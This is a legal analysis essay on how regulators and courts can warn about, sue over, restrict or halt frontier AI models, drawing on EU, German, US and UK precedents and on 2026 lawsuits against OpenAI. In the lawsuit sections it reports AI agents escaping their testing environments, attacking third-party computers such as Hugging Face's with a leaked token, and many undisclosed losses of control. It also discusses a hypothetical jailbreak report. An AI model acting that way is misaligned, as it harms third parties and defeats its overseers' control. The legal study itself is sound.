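In 2006 Bavaria's consumer protection minister announced preliminary findings about the game-meat company Berger Wild. According to Courthouse News, he said its products smelled rancid and six of nine samples had begun to rot. The company, which later went bankrupt, sued Bavaria for damages. EU food law required authorities to inform the public when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a risk to health. The Munich court hearing the case asked the EU Court of Justice whether this rule prevented Bavaria from naming a producer whose food was unfit to eat but not harmful.

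In Berger (C-636/11), the Court of Justice ruled that EU law allows national rules under which authorities name both the food and the company when the food is unfit for human consumption but not harmful to health (quoted in FoodNavigator, *German authorities acted in line with law in case against Berger Wild*, 2013). The authorities must still respect professional secrecy (Agence Europe, *Data on damaged goods authorised*, 2013). Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU strengthens #EULaw on #food #information*, welcomed the judgment but added that agencies should act only on strong procedures and reliable evidence.

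The case suggests that a rule saying when an authority *must* warn people does not automatically forbid it to warn them about something less serious. A national authority might use the same argument to publicise a moderate flaw in a model. But the Court was interpreting food law, which has an established category of food unfit for consumption, and there is no agreed equivalent for AI safeguards. Article 93 of the AI Act lists withdrawing a model among its measures but does not mention public warnings.

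Accusing a company of wrongdoing is different from warning the public. In Pergan (T-474/04), the European Commission had fined five companies for taking part in cartels in organic peroxides, a group of industrial chemicals. It was too late to bring proceedings against a sixth company, Pergan, but the Commission still described Pergan's alleged role in the reasons for its decision. Pergan disputed the account and asked the Commission to remove it before publication, but the Commission's hearing officer refused to remove most of it.

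The Court of First Instance (2007), now called the General Court, annulled that refusal. To publish details of Pergan's alleged offence, the Commission would have had to include the infringement in the decision's binding ruling (its "operative part") and address the decision to Pergan. Pergan could then have contested the finding in court. Publishing the accusation without giving Pergan that chance violated the presumption of innocence and the Commission's duty of professional secrecy.

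The Commission had also argued that the case was pointless because it had already published the decision online. The court disagreed, since the text was still harming Pergan's reputation and the Commission could otherwise escape review by publishing first.

Suppose the Commission fined one AI developer for hiding safety incidents and wrote in its reasons that a second developer had done the same. Under Pergan, it would probably have to remove that passage before publication unless it also made a finding against the second. It could still publish a test showing that the second developer's model attacked a computer it had no permission to touch, because that describes what the model did. A statement such as "The developer knew about the flaw and released the model anyway" is harder to classify, because it mentions no law but most readers would take it as an accusation.

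### What protects a company in the United States?

Congress wrote the strictest rules for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates goods such as toys and heaters. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act generally requires the agency to give a manufacturer at least 15 days' notice before publishing information that identifies it. The manufacturer can comment and have its comments published. The CPSC must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the Act's purposes. If the manufacturer disputes the information's accuracy and the CPSC still intends to publish it, the manufacturer normally gets at least five more days, during which it can ask a court to stop publication.

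The CPSC can shorten these periods if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require it. The notice rules do not apply when the CPSC has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product, or when it has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule. If the CPSC finds that it has published inaccurate or misleading information about a product's safety, it must publish a retraction in a manner equivalent to the original publication.

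Section 6(b) protects manufacturers from careless statements, but people may go on using a dangerous product during the 15-day notice period. That is a long time for an AI model that attackers can misuse the same day. It is also doubtful that a frontier model counts as a "consumer product" under the Act, and most federal agencies have no comparable rule.

Without such a statute, a company will usually struggle to get a court to review a press release. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge "final agency action", which roughly means a completed decision with legal consequences, and a press release normally changes nobody's legal rights. In Trudeau v. FTC (2006), the television salesman Kevin Trudeau claimed that the Federal Trade Commission had issued a misleading press release about its settlement with him. The federal appeals court in Washington remarked that it had never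 treated a press release of that kind as final agency action, but it rejected his case because the release was not false or misleading in the way he claimed. ACUS also cites Barry v. SEC (2012), in which a New York federal court held that a press release was not reviewable under the Act.

Constitutional claims are also difficult. In Paul v. Davis (1976), police chiefs in Kentucky had sent shops a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, who had been arrested but not convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not violate the constitutional right to due process. A claimant must also show a more tangible loss, such as the loss of a legal right. A developer would therefore have a stronger claim if an agency both called its model dangerous and barred the company from federal contracts for that reason.

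Davis could still try to sue for defamation under state law. A developer defamed by a federal agency generally can't sue, because Congress excluded libel and slander from the law that lets people sue the federal government for wrongful acts. The developer's best remedy is often to publish its own evidence, as OpenAI did after AISI reported on attacks by an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. This is easier for a company the size of OpenAI than for a small developer.

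### When does official speech become an unlawful threat?

The First Amendment sets a firmer limit when officials use threats to suppress speech. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police then visited distributors, and one stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but a reasonable distributor would not have treated its notices as mere advice.

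The Court applied the same principle in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had allegedly told insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun-rights groups. The Court ruled unanimously that the association could pursue its case. Officials may criticise a group forcefully and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten companies with government action to punish or suppress the group's speech. Judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, how the recipient understood the message, and whether it mentioned harmful consequences.

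If an official threatened a cloud company with inspections unless it dropped an AI developer that had criticised the government, the developer would have a strong First Amendment claim under Vullo. The claim is less certain if the official made the threat because the developer's model had weak safeguards. The developer would then have to show that the threat targeted speech, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model and its outputs. Either way, the official should not make the threat. Stating only that the safeguards failed a test is much safer legally, even if it leads the cloud company to drop the model.

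### What if the evidence is confidential?

An authority may have good evidence that it cannot fully publish. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, as well as the conduct of investigations and national security. But it expressly preserves authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to stop a warning just by marking its test results as confidential. The Commission could publish its conclusion and a general description of the evidence while keeping the code and any attack method secret.

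California's SB 53 exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, from the state's public records law. Journalists and researchers therefore cannot use that law to force the state to release them. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The report may reveal trends, but it will do little to help a customer decide whether to keep using a particular model.

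The exemption does not in itself forbid California from issuing a warning. Officials could publish a short statement without releasing the whole report, although they would still have to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report problems candidly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the state is ignoring a serious report or exaggerating a weak one.

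### Drafting a warning from a single report

Suppose a regulator receives a report that a series of ordinary-looking prompts gets past a model's safeguards and produces code for attacking computer networks. The researcher says that it worked in 6 of 20 attempts. Nobody else has repeated the test, and the regulator knows of no attack that used the method. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

The regulator should first send the report to the developer and try the prompts itself. Under Glykol, the government must use the sources available to it, which makes this close to a legal requirement for a German ministry. If anyone can buy access to the model, a ministry that did not try the prompts could hardly claim to have investigated as carefully as possible. A day of testing might also show whether weaker models produce the same code, which became the central dispute over Fable 5. If the developer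 can block the method within hours, ACUS's advice would favour giving it that chance before any publicity.

If the danger seems too urgent to wait for full results, the regulator could publish something like this:

> A researcher reports getting around this model's safeguards in 6 of 20 attempts and having it produce code for attacking computer networks. We have not confirmed this result. We do not know whether the code works against real systems, or whether other models can produce it. We know of no attack that used this method. The developer disputes the report, and its reply appears below. We have not found that the developer broke any law. Organisations that give the model access to their networks should limit that access while we test the claim. We will publish an update within seven days.

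The statement gives the success rate but leaves out the prompts because they would help attackers. It also recommends a precaution that would do organisations little harm if the report turns out to be wrong. Stronger wording would create different problems in the two countries.

| What the regulator says | Under German law | Under US law |
|---|---|---|
| "We have an unconfirmed report" (the draft above) | Probably lawful after a careful check, if the speaker has authority to warn | Probably lawful and hard to challenge |
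| "This model is unsafe; stop using it" | Risky, because it overstates the evidence and may act as a substitute for a ban | Hard to challenge in court, but contrary to ACUS's advice |
| "The developer broke the law" | Very risky without a finding; under Pergan, an EU body needs one that the developer can contest | ACUS would have the agency say prominently that this is only an allegation |
| "Companies that host this model can expect inspections" | A court may treat it as an order in disguise | Unlawful if the aim is to punish or suppress speech |

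The regulator must then keep the statement accurate. Under Glykol, a government acts unlawfully if it keeps spreading information that has proved incorrect, or fails to correct it while it still matters to market decisions. ACUS recommends that an agency correct a misleading statement on request, and publish the correction as nearly as possible in the same way as the original.

If a regulator cannot reproduce a reported result, the report may still have been correct, since the developer may have changed the model in the meantime. The regulator should say which version it tested and that it could not reproduce the result. If it confirms that the developer has fixed the problem, it should publish that too, because the original warning, though accurate at the time, would now mislead customers. If the researcher made a mistake, for example by counting code that did not work as a success, the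 regulator should withdraw the warning completely.

Quickly retracting a mistaken warning may not repair all the damage. In October 1971 the FDA warned that a brand of canned green beans might contain botulin, a deadly toxin, after a Marine captain and his son fell ill. Only the son had tested positive, and antibiotics he had taken for a cold turned out to have caused that result. The FDA withdrew the warning after three days, but Gellhorn reports that the company, Stokely-Van Camp, still claimed to have lost millions of dollars. The FDA's commissioner replied that when lives are at risk, an agency sometimes has to act before the science is complete. That is a good reason to warn people about possible botulism on thin evidence, since they can eat something else, but a weaker reason to rush out a warning about a model when the regulator could run the prompts itself the same day.

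## What can a court do about a model whose risks it cannot assess?

A court can make a developer hand over evidence, change how it tests or accept supervision without first deciding how dangerous its model is. It can rule on the company's conduct instead, such as whether the company kept a promise or took a precaution it knew it needed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied heavily on this approach when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. *California v. OpenAI* is the first lawsuit by a state over that summer's AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. No court is known to have ruled on his allegations.

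### What does California accuse OpenAI of?

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an insecure environment, while telling the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored the tests. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* lists the warnings that the company allegedly missed before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone spotted an agent on the open internet on 26 May, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and a software service the agents were misusing broke down on 4 July. OpenAI allegedly resumed testing on 7 July without closer monitoring, and the attack began within a week. It also did not monitor the agents' chain of thought live during training, although it did so for models its staff used. One agent noted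 during the attack that it was targeting a third party with a leaked access token.

According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had left more than 50 undisclosed. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have may count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta's remark that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" makes the incidents sound more alike than anyone has shown them to be.

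He also argues that outsiders cannot know the true risk, because OpenAI has not answered his detailed questions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as saying that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". He alleges that the company first answered his September subpoenas with a 14-page letter and no documents. The missing answers are a good reason to want a court's help, but they are not evidence of danger, because OpenAI could be withholding 50 trivial incidents or a few very serious ones.

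Bonta makes two legal claims. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and an attorney general can prove fraud under it by showing that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public. A judge could decide this by comparing what OpenAI promised about monitoring with what it did, without knowing what the models were capable of. OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

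The public nuisance claim looks harder. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares. The judge has to weigh the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct, which requires at least a rough idea of the risk. California's courts have applied nuisance law broadly, and in 2017 an appeal court upheld an order making three paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in older houses. But scientists had measured the harm from lead for decades. OpenAI can argue that the known attacks are over, that it has since changed its testing environments, and that the next attack is speculation.

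California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations, make its testing and development safe, repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each incident counts as one violation, 80 incidents would cost the defendants $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

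OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His point about other labs might persuade a legislator to regulate the whole industry, but it is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring.

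### How does a judge decide before a trial?

At trial, Bonta will have to prove that his claims are more likely true than not. The trial could be years away, and OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then. A plaintiff who cannot wait can ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case.

Federal courts apply the test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the US Navy's sonar exercises because the noise could injure whales. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The Supreme Court held that the lower courts had been too lenient in accepting a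 "possibility" of irreparable harm. It also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the whales even if that harm was irreparable, without settling how much the sonar hurt them.

California's courts use a more flexible test that considers the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A stronger showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other, although the plaintiff must have some chance of winning. Unlike a private plaintiff, the government can benefit from a presumption that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The presumption applies if a statute expressly allows injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win. The defendant can rebut it by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harms.

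Bonta's office, then led by his predecessor, Xavier Becerra, used this test in 2020 to get the same San Francisco court to order Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as contractors. The companies said they might have to suspend their services in the state. An appeal court upheld the order anyway, but voters changed the law before the order took effect.

The difference between the two tests matters a lot for a danger that is unlikely but very large. Judge Richard Posner wrote a formula for the trade-off in 1986. A court should grant the injunction if

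P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d

where P is the chance that the plaintiff wins at trial, Hₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the order, and H_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of winning, and a mistaken pause would cost the developer $1 billion. The state should then get its order if the expected harm from going without it exceeds about $2.3 billion. If the feared attack would cost $50 billion, a 5% chance of it before trial gives an expected harm of $2.5 billion, which is just enough. A 2% chance gives $1 billion, which isn't. (All these numbers are invented.)

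No existing test of a frontier model can distinguish a 2% chance of a disaster from a 5% chance. Under Winter, the plaintiff would probably lose in either case, because a 5% chance is not "likely". Under California's test, a judge would have more room to consider the size of the possible harm, but the outcome would depend on a probability that the judge would have to guess.

### Who is asking courts to stop development?

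Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI in September 2026, as part of a lawsuit he began in June. Non-profits and eight states have also asked courts to block work on new models, though the non-profits' request is much broader.

| Plaintiff | Order sought | What would let development continue |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI may not develop any AI model, or offer ChatGPT to minors in Florida | Safeguards and approval from an independent third party |
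| Eight other states | OpenAI may not develop self-improving models | OpenAI ensures that the models are aligned with human values |
| Four non-profit groups | Five companies may not develop or deploy new frontier models | Nothing specified in press reports |

Uthmeier's most unusual argument is that OpenAI has already endorsed his request. He quotes its executives' calls for the industry to slow down, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. He also quotes Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member who sees "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the near term, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. These statements are useful evidence that outsiders are not simply imagining the danger. They do not amount to consent, because asking for rules that bind every developer is different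 from agreeing to stop alone. They also do not establish that OpenAI broke Florida's consumer law, which the court has to decide.

Even a successful motion might achieve little, because injunctions under Florida's statute are "effective throughout the state" and OpenAI develops its models in California. The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

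The eight states' request has a different problem, which is that nobody knows how to ensure that a self-improving model is aligned with human values, or how to check a company's claim that it has done so. A judge who granted the order as worded would either impose a permanent ban or let OpenAI decide when it had complied. A court could at least check whether an independent body had signed off, as Florida's condition requires, but it would also need to say who counts as independent and what they should look for. Such a broad halt would also face constitutional objections.

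The non-profits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, sued in the San Francisco court four days before Bonta did and rely on the same two bodies of law. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. That may be enough to give them standing, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

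If the non-profits won a preliminary injunction, they would normally have to post a bond to cover the companies' losses if the order proved wrong. A month-long halt could cost five of the world's richest companies far more than any charity owns. A judge has some discretion over the amount of the bond. The state is exempt from posting one, so Bonta is much better placed than a private group to ask for an early halt.

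### How can a court get the evidence?

A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools than the voluntary access that METR and Britain's AISI must negotiate. In California, each side can demand to inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's relevant things and electronic records. A judge could therefore let the state's experts test a model on OpenAI's premises, or make the company produce its internal reports on all 80 or so incidents. OpenAI could object that a demand is too burdensome or exposes trade secrets, but the judge would rule on the objection.

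Publishers suing OpenAI over copyright have already used this kind of power. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant and that its users expected privacy. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

Courts seldom reject such a demand because the material is confidential. The judge can issue a protective order that limits the material to lawyers and outside experts, or read it privately before deciding who else may see it. In California, a judge may seal evidence filed for trial only after finding an interest that overrides the public's right to see it, but much of what the parties exchange is never filed. Bonta could learn what happened in the undisclosed incidents and still be barred from disclosing it until trial.

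Courts can also change who loses when information is missing. California's Evidence Code lets a judge or jury consider a party's failure to explain evidence against it, and any wilful suppression of evidence. If a company disobeys an order to produce documents, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved. For example, if OpenAI refused a court order to produce its records of the 80 incidents, the judge could assume that its monitoring had failed in the way Bonta alleges. OpenAI's unsatisfying answers to his subpoenas did not automatically have this effect, because no court had yet ordered it to comply. The company may also withhold its lawyers' advice without the judge or jury holding that against it.

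Expert witnesses have to explain what the evidence means. In federal court, the judge must check that an expert's method is reliable, for instance by asking whether anyone can test it and how often it is wrong. California judges similarly exclude opinions based on speculation. An expert could reliably use the logs to reconstruct how an agent got out of its testing environment, but would struggle to defend a figure for the chance of another escape next year, as METR's three incompatible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

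Each side picks experts who support its case, but judges can also appoint their own. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling thousands of claims that silicone breast implants had caused disease, appointed a panel of four scientists to review the research. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases. This was a good way to settle a dispute that paid experts on both sides had prolonged, but it took about two years. A panel reviewing a frontier model would need to finish in weeks to be useful before the model's successor came out, and the developer would have to give the panel access from the first day.

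### What can a court order short of a halt?

The mildest remedy is a declaration that someone acted unlawfully, without an order to stop. *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020) is probably the most useful example for AI. Ed Bridges challenged the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. The English Court of Appeal had no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer would not reveal how it had trained the system. The judges ruled that the police had broken their equality duty anyway, because they had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, either directly or through independent verification. The court granted a declaration and left the force to correct the breach.

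The court thus avoided the technical question and decided instead whether somebody responsible had looked into it. The duty in *Bridges* applied to a public body, so the ruling would not directly bind a private developer. But a hospital or police force that buys an AI model is in much the same position as South Wales Police, and could not use the developer's trade secrets as an excuse for failing to check. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test facial recognition software for bias.

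British courts can also declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, but the Act stays in force. The House of Lords did this in December 2004 with a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, and most of the detainees stayed in custody until Parliament replaced the law the following March. No court could use this remedy against an AI company. It might matter if Parliament let a minister shut down models without a fair hearing. A court could then declare the law incompatible, but a developer would still have to obey it until Parliament acted.

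American courts have a similar option when an agency has made a decision badly. They normally cancel the decision, but they can send it back for better reasons and leave it in force meanwhile, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. Judges consider how serious the error is and how much disruption cancelling would cause. In 2012 a federal appeals court found that the Environmental Protection Agency had made mistakes in a decision on pollution credits for a new power plant in California. The court left the decision in force, partly because stopping construction might have caused blackouts.

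For a frontier model, this remedy would favour whatever the agency had already decided. While the agency reviewed the model properly, customers could go on using one it had approved carelessly, and one it had banned for poor reasons would stay banned. A judge who chose this remedy should set a deadline, because an agency whose decision stays in force has little reason to hurry.

A company can also settle an urgent case by giving the court an undertaking, a formal promise that the court can enforce. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the country's High Court to restrict how the social network X used Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made the promise permanent in September, and the commission dropped the case. Grok stayed available throughout. The court never decided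 whether the training had been lawful, so the case left other developers with no ruling to follow. The commission would need access to X's training systems to be sure that X kept its promise.

If a court doubts that a company will report honestly, it can appoint a monitor. The 2002 judgment that ended the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three software experts. Microsoft chose one, the government side chose one, and those two chose the third. The committee could read Microsoft's source code and interview its staff, and Microsoft paid for its work. Supervision lasted until 2011 because Microsoft was slow to produce technical documents that competitors needed.

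This looks like a good model for *California v. OpenAI*. Monitors bound by confidentiality could read the reports on every loss of control and tell the judge whether the 27 public incidents were typical of the rest. They could also check whether OpenAI really watched its agents during tests. The Microsoft judgment's rule that nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in court is not worth copying, because the judge should be able to act if OpenAI's monitors find a serious breach.

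Finally, a court can forbid one use of a product without banning the whole product. In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep the shopping agent in its Comet browser out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had given the agent permission, but Amazon had not. The judge did not have to assess Comet's overall safety, and people could still use it on other websites. Amazon could check compliance from its own records. The appeals court put the order on hold later that month, so the agent could keep shopping on Amazon for the time being.

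An order like this works when the harm comes from a use that someone can identify and block. A court could, for example, forbid OpenAI from running hacking tests on any computer connected to the internet, without restricting ChatGPT. An order against "dangerous" uses of a general-purpose model would be far harder to write, because neither the company nor the judge could say in advance which uses those were.

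### Do judges know enough?

A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI showed that it had proper safety measures. According to his Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, not the courts. Judges themselves sometimes sound doubtful about the courts' role. During a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Elena Kagan joked that the Supreme Court's members were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet".

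In a 1976 case about lead in petrol, two American judges disagreed about how courts should review an agency's technical decisions. David Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for technically illiterate judges to review scientific evidence, and wanted them to check only that the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given judges the job of reviewing such decisions, so they had to learn enough to do it. Leventhal's argument is stronger when an agency has already done the scientific work and a judge only needs to check whether its reasoning is coherent. Bazelon's worry is more serious in the AI cases, because there is often no expert agency's decision to review. Florida, for example, is asking a state trial judge to supervise the development of frontier models almost from scratch.

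The closest precedent is a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation because they feared the machine might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case without examining the physics, because American involvement was too limited for the environmental law they relied on to apply. An appeals court agreed in 2010 that the case could not go ahead, and called the feared injury speculative.

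The law professor Eric E. Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that a judge could have done more. A judge who cannot follow the physics can still ask whether the people vouching for the collider's safety had an interest in the answer, and how often their arguments had changed. Judges routinely ask both questions about witnesses, and both apply to AI developers. The AI plaintiffs start from a stronger position than the collider's opponents did, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into other people's computers.

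Judges who cannot assess a model's risks can still decide who should bear the harm from a mistake, as they do in every injunction. OpenAI could record and report each loss of control at little cost, while the owners of the computers its agents attack cannot protect themselves from a test they know nothing about. That seems reason enough to order the records and the monitoring, even if the judge has no idea how likely another attack is. Wrongly ordering OpenAI to stop developing models would cost far more, so a judge should want more evidence before doing it. Justice Robert Jackson's doubts in 1944 about courts restraining wartime governments apply to emergencies that unfold in hours. But the disputes in these lawsuits are slower, and the judge in San Francisco has time to ask for the records first.

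## What legal limits apply to an order that restricts or halts a model?

An agency that wants to stop a model needs a law that authorises the order, and it must normally hear the developer before the order takes effect or soon afterwards. In the EU it also needs some scientific evidence of the danger, although that evidence can fall well short of proof. In the United States the developer may also have free speech rights, but courts have not settled how far those protect a model. Judges have rarely applied any of these rules to AI. The main exception is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which two courts reached opposite results in 2026 on much the same events.

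### Does the agency have the power?

American courts have twice ruled on attempts to shut down TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and the government lost the first time because it used the wrong law. In September 2020 the Commerce Department was about to use an emergency law on foreign economic threats to make app stores stop offering TikTok. Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the ban because that law does not let the government regulate personal communications or "informational materials" such as films and photographs. He thought the government had shown that China was a serious threat but had weaker evidence about TikTok itself. The security concern had hardly changed by 2024, when Congress passed a statute aimed at TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025.

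Courts are most suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping power based on vague wording. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended a national eviction freeze that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had based on a law about stopping the spread of disease. The law gave examples such as fumigation and pest control, and the Court wanted clearer permission from Congress for something so large. In February 2026 the Court also held that the emergency law used against TikTok in 2020 does not authorise tariffs.

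An American agency that interpreted a general consumer protection law as allowing it to withdraw a frontier model would face the same objection. The European Commission has a stronger legal basis in Article 93 of the AI Act, which expressly mentions withdrawal, than in its emergency power.

### How can export controls reach a model that stays on its server?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export goods, software or technology. A model's weights probably fit one of those categories. The Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

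Sending the weights to a data centre in Dubai would therefore be an export. But when someone in Dubai uses a model hosted in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that a company does not export anything merely by providing computing power over the internet. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not reach it. (They were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, and the bill did not become law.)

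The government's strongest reply is the deemed exports rule, but that rule only covers foreign staff who can read the weights or source code. A few of the model's answers, such as detailed instructions for making a restricted item, might count as controlled technology. The Act also lets the department regulate the goods and services Americans provide to help foreign military and intelligence agencies. The letter about Fable 5 cited rules of this kind, but they would fit a customer suspected of working for Chinese intelligence much better than an ordinary user such as a novelist in Paris.

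Export controls generally do not apply to software that the developer has already published for anyone to download, so they are of little use against an open model.

A developer will struggle to get a court to consider these doubts. The 2018 Act exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department does not have to consult anyone first, and a judge cannot cancel a licence requirement just because it was arbitrary or badly reasoned.

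The developer can still argue that the department went completely beyond its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company claimed that the department could not put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was willing to hear the argument but required an extreme error, which the company had not shown. In 2025, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Constitutional claims have better prospects because courts do not treat them as barred unless Congress clearly says so. A developer could also ignore the order and raise its objections if the government prosecuted it, but few executives would do this because they could go to prison if the objections failed.

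### Is halting a model censorship?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before publication, and American courts almost never allow one. In June 1971 the Nixon administration got temporary orders that stopped the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three, 17 days after the first article appeared. Justice Potter Stewart agreed that some of the documents should stay secret, but voted against the government because he could not say that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Almost no evidence about a frontier model's risks would meet that standard.

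One judge did stop a publication because the possible harm was so large. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a magazine planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom to publish, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. A statute also expressly allowed injunctions to protect nuclear secrets. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

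Supporters of a halt would like Warren's reasoning, since he acted on a small chance of an enormous harm. But it is weak authority because no appeal court ruled on it. The way the case ended also suggests that trying to suppress a model's weights may fail once a few people have copied them.

Both cases concerned documents for people to read, but a model also carries out tasks. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper court review. The judges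 stressed that they were not ruling on all software.

The court withdrew the ruling a few months later to rehear the case with more judges, but the government then relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it said the government could restrict code based on what it does if the restriction met a less demanding test.

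*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson, argues that the First Amendment generally covers a model's outputs, because developers decide how their models should answer and users have their own right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. The argument about users seems stronger because it does not depend on whether the developer meant to say anything. It is also supported by a 1965 Supreme Court ruling that Americans have a right to receive foreign political mail, even though the senders could hardly claim First Amendment protection themselves.

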